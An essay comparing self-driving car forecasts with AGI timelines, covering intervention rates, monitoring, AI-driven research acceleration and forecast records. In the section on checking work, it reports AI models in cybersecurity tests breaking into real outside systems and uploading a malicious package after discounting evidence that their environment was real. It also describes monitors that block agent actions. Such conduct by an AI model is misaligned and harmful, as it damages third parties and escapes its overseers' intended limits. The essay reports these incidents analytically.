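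But most of this help is more visible than the help robotaxis get. The person who corrects a coding agent is normally the person using it, and knows how often it goes wrong. OpenAI also published its intervention rate, which robotaxi companies did not do for years. People who hear only that an agent finished the job are the ones likely to be misled.

The need for human help also seems to be falling. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Some of its teams held sessions where colleagues could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Staff report that the agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so AI was probably replacing human helpers for this task, though somebody still had to decide whether the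 result was any good.

### How strongly each feature recurs

The grades below concern how clearly each feature appears in AGI forecasting, whether or not the forecasts turn out to be right.

| Feature | Evidence that it recurs | Evidence against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with money at stake | Leaders of AI and chip companies give the best-known dates, with far more invested than in cars | Legg's date is older than DeepMind, and many engineers share the optimism | Strong |
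| Dates that recede | Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human | Legg's date has held, Hassabis's has moved closer, and OpenAI says it met its intern goal | Weak |
| Definitions that loosen | Claims of AGI with no definition, and OpenAI's rewording of its 2028 goal | Legg names the lower standard openly, and sceptics often raise theirs | Strong |
| Reasoning from one result to general ability | Reactions to o3, and very uneven results from the same model | Benchmarks cover many tasks, and the public can test the products | Partial |
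| Human help that observers do not see | Interventions in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Users see the help they give, OpenAI published the rate, and unaided success has doubled since March | Partial |

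## Where does the comparison fail?

People who think self-driving cars are a poor guide to AGI usually cite one or more of six differences. The strongest are that another copy of a model costs far less than another robotaxi, and that AI can do some of the research that improves AI. The claim that cars run on special-purpose software is the weakest, because the leading companies have replaced much of that software with general models.

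### Checking work before it does harm

Driving is easy most of the time, but in rare moments a mistake can kill someone. Paul Christiano argues that few other jobs depend so heavily on avoiding mistakes. A software engineer can think about code, test it and change it, while a driver makes many quick decisions with no chance to check them. In many jobs, he adds, exceptional moments matter more for the opportunities they offer than for the mistakes they risk. He therefore sees little reason to expect reliability problems to hold back AI in software as much as they held back self-driving cars.

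Checking can supply some of the reliability that an AI lacks. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred changes to a program. Automatic tests catch 90% of those mistakes, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the rest. If the two checks are independent, the share of changes that still go wrong is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The agent has two nines of reliability, but the whole process has four. In practice the tests and the reviewer will tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller.

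Many mistakes in desk work can also be corrected afterwards, while a robotaxi crash can't be undone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Andrej Karpathy's reply, in his interview with Patel, is that serious software has the same problem as driving. A mistake in code that people rely on can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called it "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". He exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which people largely accept what the AI writes. Patel added that agents work fast, so mistakes that are rare per unit of work can be frequent on the calendar. If a company runs a thousand copies of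 an agent, and each makes one catastrophic mistake in seven years of continuous running, the company will have one every

7 × 365 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.6 days.

Events in 2026 gave Karpathy's reply some support. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards may limit the damage but can't prevent it once the agent can act on live systems.

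The models in those tests were told to attack something, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would cause harm. Companies can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September, one of the company's monitoring systems examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The figures don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

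A self-driving car's decisions can also be checked before they take effect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system that inspects every path the driving software proposes and stops any that would break a limit or risk a collision. But this system has to decide almost immediately, so it can't leave a difficult case for a person to review later.

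The difference Christiano describes therefore holds for drafts, analyses and code that hasn't gone live, which make up a lot of office work. It mostly disappears when an agent can send payments, change a running system or log in to someone else's computer without anyone approving it first.

### The computer in the car

Neural networks generally improve as they get bigger. An AI company can run a large model across many chips in a data centre, while a carmaker has to fit its model into the car. Patel guessed that driving models had only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns, though he said he had no idea what the real models were like. Language models have many billions. If self-driving cars improved slowly because their models had to be small, AI in a data centre may not face the same delay.

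Electric power is the most obvious limit on a car's computer, but it turns out to be a loose one. One of Tesla's self-driving chips draws about 36 watts. A car with a 55-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts ten hours in slow traffic uses 5.5 kilowatts on average, so the chip takes

0.036 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.65%

of the energy. The table shows what happens to the range if the computer draws more power and everything else stays the same.

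| Computer | Power | Range lost to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chip | 36 watts | 0.7% |
| Ten times as much | 360 watts | 6% |
| A hundred times as much | 3,600 watts | 40% |

Tesla could have used ten times the power for the car's computer and lost about as much range as a driver might on a cold morning. A hundredfold increase would have made the car impractical, at least with chips of the same efficiency.

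Cost limits the computer in a family car more than the one in a robotaxi, because a family car sits idle most of the day. If a bigger computer added $45,000 to the price, a figure chosen only for illustration, few families would pay it. But Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars were giving an estimated 630,000 rides a week this autumn, or about 8,600 rides per car per year. At that rate, the extra $45,000 would come to about $1 a ride over five years, which a robotaxi company could probably afford if the computer made the service much better.

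Response time is a harder problem, and a larger budget doesn't solve it. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet a second. Language models produce answers piece by piece and can take an unpredictable amount of time. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov on an object that appears from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." Waymo found that vision-language models, which handle both images and text, were good at reasoning about a scene but "too slow for real-time control". A car could send its images to a bigger model in a data centre, but that would add network delay and leave the car stuck wherever the signal failed.

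Waymo gets part of the benefit of large models without running them in its cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's engineers train large "teacher" models, then train smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, and only the students drive. The teachers are also too big to use in the cloud when Waymo simulates hundreds of millions of miles. Data centres therefore have a practical limit too, because even if they can run a very large model once, running it billions of times may cost too much.

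Karpathy told Patel that AI used for office work on a large scale will also face some pressure to respond quickly. But someone who asks an AI to check a contract can usually wait ten minutes, and the AI can use that time to reason and look for its own mistakes. So the difference remains for most desk work, mainly because of response time, but it is much smaller for live work such as telephone calls.

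### The cost of another copy

Someone has to build, insure, clean and charge every new robotaxi, whereas another copy of an AI model needs only computing time. Its developer can also spread the cost of training across all users. Patel thought this might be the more important difference, and Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

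Brooks accepts that software costs nothing to copy, but only "if the machines already exist". For the most capable AI models, they often don't exist yet, which is why OpenAI has committed so much money to infrastructure. Agents that work all day aren't especially cheap either. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users got through as much as $23,000 a day. Dividing the median cost by the average running time gives a rough price of

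$2,400 ÷ (5.7 × 8) ≈ $53 an hour.

That is about twice the $25 an hour that Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders set as their threshold for transformative AGI. The comparison is loose, because list prices exceed what OpenAI pays to run its own models and an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person would. Still, it suggests that "cheap" should mean cheap relative to a car or to an expert's salary.

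Even so, AI companies can add copies much faster than Waymo can add cars. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per day of human labour in mid-August and 5.7 in October, nearly doubling in about two months if the two measures are comparable. Waymo's fleet took 15 months, from August 2025 to November 2026, to grow by a factor of 2.4. Waymo also needs official permission for its cars, and according to Brooks it is allowed to operate about 4,000 in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

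AI models are also faster to test because they are easy to copy. A hundred cars would have to drive for years to show that they are as safe as human drivers, whereas an AI company can give the same set of problems to thousands of copies of a model overnight. These tests are useful only to the extent that the problems resemble real work, and copies of one model will tend to share its faults. Ease of copying is therefore a strong reason to expect AI to spread faster than robotaxis once it works, but a weaker reason to expect it to start working sooner.

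### Special-purpose parts and general models

In the mid-2010s, engineers built a driving system from many separate programs, such as one to detect pedestrians, one to track cars and one to detect when the light turned green. Waymo now calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes impossible to maintain on a large scale. Engineers had to anticipate what information each part would need. A general model instead learns from a huge amount of text and images, so it starts with some information about what a fire engine, a wedding procession or a fallen tree is.

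Patel suggested that if today's models already have the perception and common sense that early self-driving cars lacked, deploying them in a new field should be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that a skill may be easier to get as part of a general model than to build on its own, but he questioned how much of it comes "for free".

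Car companies have since run something close to an experiment on this question by adopting general models themselves. Tesla replaced its old code with a single network that learns the whole task, from camera images to steering. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had liked separate modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

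Waymo moved more gradually. Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) presented a research prototype built on Google's Gemini model. EMMA used only cameras, could handle only short stretches of video, and needed to run faster. By December 2025 Waymo's commercial cars were using a related design with three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so that the car can react quickly. The second is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn round. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Waymo trains the parts together, so a poor decision leads to changes in all of them.

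Understanding AI concludes that the companies' systems now differ less than their marketing suggests. But Waymo has kept its lidar, its detailed maps and its separate safety check. Dolgov told the site that a single model like EMMA makes getting started very easy but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

Waymo's record since the change fits both Patel's view and Karpathy's. The company went from five places to 14 within nine months of 2026, as one would expect if a car with general knowledge adapts more easily to a new city. Waymo also raised $16 billion that February, so the models don't account for all of the growth. But in November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway, though they had presumably had a vision-language model for about a year to help them understand such unusual scenes.

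The self-driving systems of 2018 differed from the kind of AI that companies build now, which is a good reason not to treat their failures as failures of current AI. But that difference has largely disappeared. Waymo's system now has some of Gemini's knowledge, so when it mishandles a situation, people forecasting what general models can do have more reason to take notice than they did in 2018.

### AI that works on AI

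Self-driving cars help improve later versions only in a limited way. Waymo's software searches the fleet's records for poor driving, and Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. This gives Waymo more training examples, but the cars don't design the next driving system. AI agents, by contrast, write code and run experiments for their own successors, so each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

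OpenAI's figures show the extent to which its agents completed research tasks unaided. The Rundown AI reports the results by task length, and Udinmwen reports them for two kinds of work.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% |
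| Writing code that serves models to users | Not given | 25% |

The agents' success doubled on the shorter tasks and almost tripled on the longer ones in seven months. Part of the gain may be because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

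The 25% matters because a research project needs many kinds of work, and the slowest can hold up everything else. If AI makes three quarters of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.1.

Even if the AI's share took no time, the factor could not exceed four. OpenAI similarly warned in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching its figures for agents, and said that people still set the research priorities.

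Anthropic measures automation on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, which IT之家 compares to the levels of driving automation. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. For this figure, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would help because a model is poorly placed to grade its own share of the work.

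The resemblance to the driving levels is also misleading. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. A Level 4 car needs no supervisor, so in this respect AL4 is closer to Level 2, at which the driver has to watch the road. Waymo calls trying to reach full autonomy by improving a Level 2 system "a false summit", partly because human supervisors smooth over problems without noticing. If that is also true of AI research, the last step from AL4 to AL5 could be much longer than it looks.

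The best evidence of AI's overall effect on the pace of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and without its help the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

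The result depends on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take just over five years at 1.9 times that pace, nine at 1.1 times and three and a half at 2.9 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than one about well-defined tasks. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

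Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment much further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He says that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. His conclusion therefore relies heavily on unreleased models and on evidence he has not seen.

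Even so, this difference holds at the low end of METR's range, because robotaxis never did any of the research behind their successors. How much it should shorten an AGI forecast is far less certain. Coding agents may also eventually help self-driving cars, since they can work on driving software as well as on language models.

### Ability and deployment

Ford promised a car "in commercial operation", so trouble with a factory, a permit or an insurer could have made it miss its date even if the software worked. Those delays wouldn't disprove a prediction that an AI will only be able to do a job by 2030. If car forecasts were about deployment and AGI forecasts are about ability, the cars' lateness should be weaker evidence against the AGI forecasts.

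The 2023 survey of AI researchers doesn't give a straightforward estimate of the delay between capability and deployment. Its median dates for machines that outperform people at every task (2047) and for the full automation of labour (2116) were 69 years apart, but respondents were told to ignore adoption.

The earlier round gives another reason for doubt. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between them shrank from 104 years to 69, but businesses can't have become that much faster at adopting technology in a year. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey therefore gives no usable figure for the delay between ability and use.

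In his August 2026 essay on time scales, Brooks says that a new research idea takes ten to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a well-engineered software product then typically takes 20 years or more to spread. His example is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969. A free version, Linux, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake".

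Linux is a weak basis for a general rule because it is only one operating system, and it had to displace products that companies already depended on. Coding agents have spread much faster among the people best placed to use them. Karpathy said in October 2025 that Claude Code and Codex had hardly existed a year before, and by August 2026 Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. But Anthropic makes Claude and employs many programmers. Brooks could be right about hospitals and insurers but badly wrong about AI companies, and AI can speed up AI research even if no hospital adopts it.

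Forecasts of technical readiness and forecasts of deployment also don't divide neatly between AI and self-driving cars, so each forecast has to be classified separately. Musk's December 2015 prediction was about when a Tesla would be technically ready, and his planned coast-to-coast drive was only a demonstration, yet he missed both dates. Some AI forecasts, such as Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, were about deployment.

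Waymo's history gives a rough idea of how much of the delay a forecaster can ignore when predicting only what AI will be able to do. If Karpathy took his perfect ride in 2014, Waymo needed about six more years to offer driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix, in October 2020, and another five years and four months to reach its tenth city. The forecaster can ignore much of the second wait, but not all of it, because the cars also had to learn to handle harder streets. The forecaster still has to allow for a delay like the first, which Waymo spent mostly on making the cars reliable enough to work without a driver.

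## How much should one missed forecast change an estimate of when AGI arrives?

Paul Christiano has forecast both robotaxis and transformative AI, and has described how much his mistake about robotaxis affected his view of transformative AI. With hindsight, he thinks his 60% forecast for robotaxis in ten US cities by July 2023 should have been 30% to 40%. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 35%, the middle of his revised range, is about 0.54 to 1, so the revision divides his odds by almost three.

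He changed his AI forecast much less. In July 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at roughly 30%. He said that self-driving cars and a lifetime of seeing things take surprisingly long had lowered that forecast, but not below 30%. He did not say what it would have been otherwise.

Christiano has reasons for treating the two forecasts differently. He had looked into robotaxis only briefly and given too little weight to specialists' doubts, but by 2023 he had spent thousands of hours thinking about transformative AI, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. The missed forecast moves an AGI estimate later if the lesson is that things take longer than people expect, but earlier if the lesson is to trust specialists more. One reader fairly objected that extra hours don't help someone whose model is flawed or biased. Christiano also chose which researchers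 to respect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

In the same discussion, another reader asked whether he would bet at even odds on ten cities by July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of two and a half years, or January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest US cities to have self-driving cars that the public could hail. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable the number was.

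Waymo's tenth city opened in late February 2026, a month or two after his median, or in April at the earliest if anyone must be able to hail a ride. (Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities, but Waymo's Bay Area service covers San Jose, which is, so the count is the same.) His accuracy could be luck, since he said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. But someone who had concluded from the lost bets that driverless cars always take twice as long as expected would have doubled his two and a half years to five and missed by more than two years.

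### A miss in the other direction

Christiano has also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In November 2021 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected faster progress, exchanged forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by 16/8, or two to one. The missed robotaxi deadline favours a doubter who had said 20% over Christiano by the same ratio.

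Before the Olympiad result was known, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double his odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, on one surprising result. He thought the contest would be direct evidence about powerful AI, whereas a taxi service is much less direct evidence.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

Christiano is one forecaster, but enough forecasts about AI have now been settled to check whether people in general expect progress too soon. Todd compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also graded his own forecasts from a March 2025 article and an expert panel that August.

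| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
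| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who had assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

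Todd chose what to grade, and he had already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he may be inclined to notice surprises that favour that view. But he also reports results that don't favour it. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and his median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only 18 months of one boom, which is a short and possibly unusual period.

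Forecasters in an older and larger set of predictions also underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in other technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a 2022 tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions have known outcomes. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the math Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI tests, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

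But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and machines removed 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts missed by more on both questions. Someone who had concluded from self-driving cars that new technology arrives late would have done well on these questions and badly on the AI ones.

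AI forecasts show the same split. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a forecasting website and found no bias overall. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT was released, so the results come mostly from a calmer period in AI.

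### Forecasts that proved too early

Like the car executives, people who expect the most from AI have often predicted too much too soon. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 public predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated what would happen. One person predicted that a newly released AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so the sample overrepresents that group.

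One of the nine gave a 60% chance that during 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. That forecast was about nine months too early, while the researchers who said 2054 were about 28 years too late. A list of failed predictions would include the first and could easily leave out the second, because people rarely publicize the failure of a forecast that something will take decades.

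*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, is a better test because it makes so many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, they had expected AI to score 85% on a test of repairing real software by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

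Until November, that looked like a mild case of the self-driving error. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds of this happening before 2029.

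The main cause was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The forecasters took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past, and even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They were right to take the surprise seriously. But a result that unlikely under a model can also mean that the measurement is inaccurate, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This one uncertain measurement changed their forecasts by a year or more, much more than Christiano changed his after losing a dozen bets.

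None of these records settles who is right about AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so people have to judge the field by its forecasts of smaller milestones, and success at those is a poor guide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines better than people at every task by 2030. The median forecast was close on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), too high on the software-repair test (88% against 80.9%), and far too low on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

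### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine evidence from late and early arrivals. Suppose we want to know whether forecasters in a booming AI field usually predict dates that are too early. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Chance if forecasters usually name dates that are too soon | Chance if they have no bias |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives late | 0.7 | 0.4 |
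| It arrives on time | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It arrives early | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Start at even odds, 1 to 1, that forecasters have the bias. Self-driving cars then arrive late. The odds become

1 × (0.7 ÷ 0.4) = 1.75,

which is a probability of 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 64%. Next, two other things arrive early:

1.75 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.44,

which is a probability of about 30%. The late cars were a reason to suspect a bias, but two early arrivals were enough to make it less likely than it seemed at the start.

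One late arrival moves the estimate so little because things often arrive late even when forecasters are unbiased. The 0.4 in the table is a guess, but not an outlandish one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, which looked only a year ahead, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so a third failed outright.

The calculation's most important assumption, that the cases are independent given whether the bias exists, is often false. The Olympiad gold, the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium problem all depended on AI models that had become much better at reasoning, so counting them as three early arrivals largely means counting one advance three times. If the two early arrivals in the example are a single event, the odds end at 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, and the probability is 47% instead of 30%.

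The same mistake is even easier to make with cars. Eighteen of the executives' forecasts on Rodney Brooks's slide came due and failed. The executives had been watching one another, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 18. Counting each failure separately would put the odds of a bias at 1.75 to the 18th power, or nearly 24,000 to 1.

The example also assumes that everyone who makes forecasts in a boom shares one tendency. A car executive in 2016 and an AI researcher answering an anonymous survey in 2024 had different reasons for naming a date and may well have different biases. If the car industry has little in common with AI laboratories, the likelihoods should be closer together than 0.7 and 0.4, and the estimate should change less than it does in the example.

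### Driving, Go, protein structure and mathematics

The estimate also depends on which cases one counts, and this choice can matter more than the arithmetic. Go, protein structure and mathematics are the usual counterexamples to driving.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top player without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins very accurately. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. This is weaker evidence than Coulom's guess, because Ramakrishnan said it after the event. Biologists had also been working on the problem for about 50 years, and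 anyone who expected a quick answer in the 1970s was badly wrong. Major results in mathematics also arrived early, and this is better documented, because researchers surveyed less than two years before had predicted them for 2054.

A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how the choice of cases affects the answer. It assumes at the start that every rate of lateness is equally likely. If s out of n past cases were late, the chance that the next one is late is then

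(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

| Reference class | Cases | Late | Chance that the next is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard intellectual problems | Go, protein structure, mathematics | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Famous AI problems | The same three and driving | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Technology that has to work physically on a commercial scale | Driving, renewable hydrogen, removing carbon dioxide from air | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| AI taking over people's work | Driving, radiology, office agents, programming | 4 of 4 | 83% |

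When driving is included in three of the four classes, the answer ranges from 33% to 83%. These percentages are rough because each class has only three or four cases, but more careful calculation could not remove the disagreement.

The last class includes three predictions that AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. Two of them, about agents joining the workforce and AI writing 90% of code, had deadlines in 2025. The third is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But the site graded the prediction by employment, while Hinton's claim was about ability. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if a machine read scans better, so employment is a fairer test of predictions about jobs than about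 what AI can do.

A forecast that AI will make major scientific discoveries belongs nearer the top of the table, where answers are easier to check, while a forecast that companies will hand most office work to AI belongs nearer the bottom. People who disagree about AGI timelines may be thinking of different rows.

Another problem with the table is that "late" depends on whose forecast is checked. Driving was late by the dates executives gave in public, and mathematics was early by the dates researchers gave in a survey, so some of the apparent difference between the fields may be a difference between executives and researchers. The most relevant record for judging a laboratory leader's AGI date is that of laboratory leaders' past forecasts. According to Todd, these have been a little too optimistic, even during a period when almost everyone else was too cautious.

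When Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median forecast was 2026 for AI to write high-school essays and 2027 for it to drive trucks. Language models were writing passable essays by early 2023, at least three years ahead of the forecast. The truck date is next year, and AI would have to improve very quickly to replace drivers on every road and in all weather by then. The same researchers, asked in the same few weeks, were too pessimistic about writing and will probably prove too optimistic about driving.

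### Doubling a three-year forecast

A cruder method is to calculate how many times longer self-driving cars took than predicted, then multiply the predicted time to AGI by the same factor. For limited taxi services, the factor is about two. In August 2016, the start-up nuTonomy hoped to have self-driving taxis in ten cities by 2020, a little over four years away. Waymo was the first company to do it, nine and a half years after August 2016.

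Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. The table shows several corrections to the three-year figure.

| Correction | Basis | Three years from October 2026 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The forecast as given | October 2029 |
| Divide by 0.75 | Pace of the measures in *AI 2027*, as of July 2026 | October 2030 |
| Double | Robotaxis in ten cities | October 2032 |
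| Triple | The slow end of Todd's range for company leaders | October 2035 |
| Multiply by at least 5.5 | Musk's two years for complete autonomy, still unfulfilled after 11 | April 2043 or later |

Doubling the forecast of three years gives 2032, which is still very soon for something as large as AGI. To get from that forecast to the middle of the century, a sceptic has to compare AGI with a car that can drive anywhere, or doubt the forecast for reasons unrelated to cars. The corrections also assume that errors grow in proportion to the wait, which may be wrong. Todd's range came from promises about the next six months and may not hold over three years.

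Doubling the wait outright treats the bias as certain. Suppose instead that forecasts take twice as long if the bias exists and come true on time if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the bias, the average wait is

3 × (1 + p) years.

At even odds, that is 4.5 years. It rises to 4.9 years after the late cars, when p is 64%, and falls to 3.9 years after the two early arrivals, when p is 30%. With these invented numbers, the self-driving episode makes the expected date of AGI about five months later, and the two early arrivals then make it a year earlier.

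Stretching a forecast also doesn't rule out the original date. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and the median wait is doubled to six years. The chance that it arrives within the first three is then

1 − 2^(−3/6) ≈ 29%.

Someone who accepts the full correction from self-driving cars would therefore still put the chance of AGI by October 2029 above one in four.
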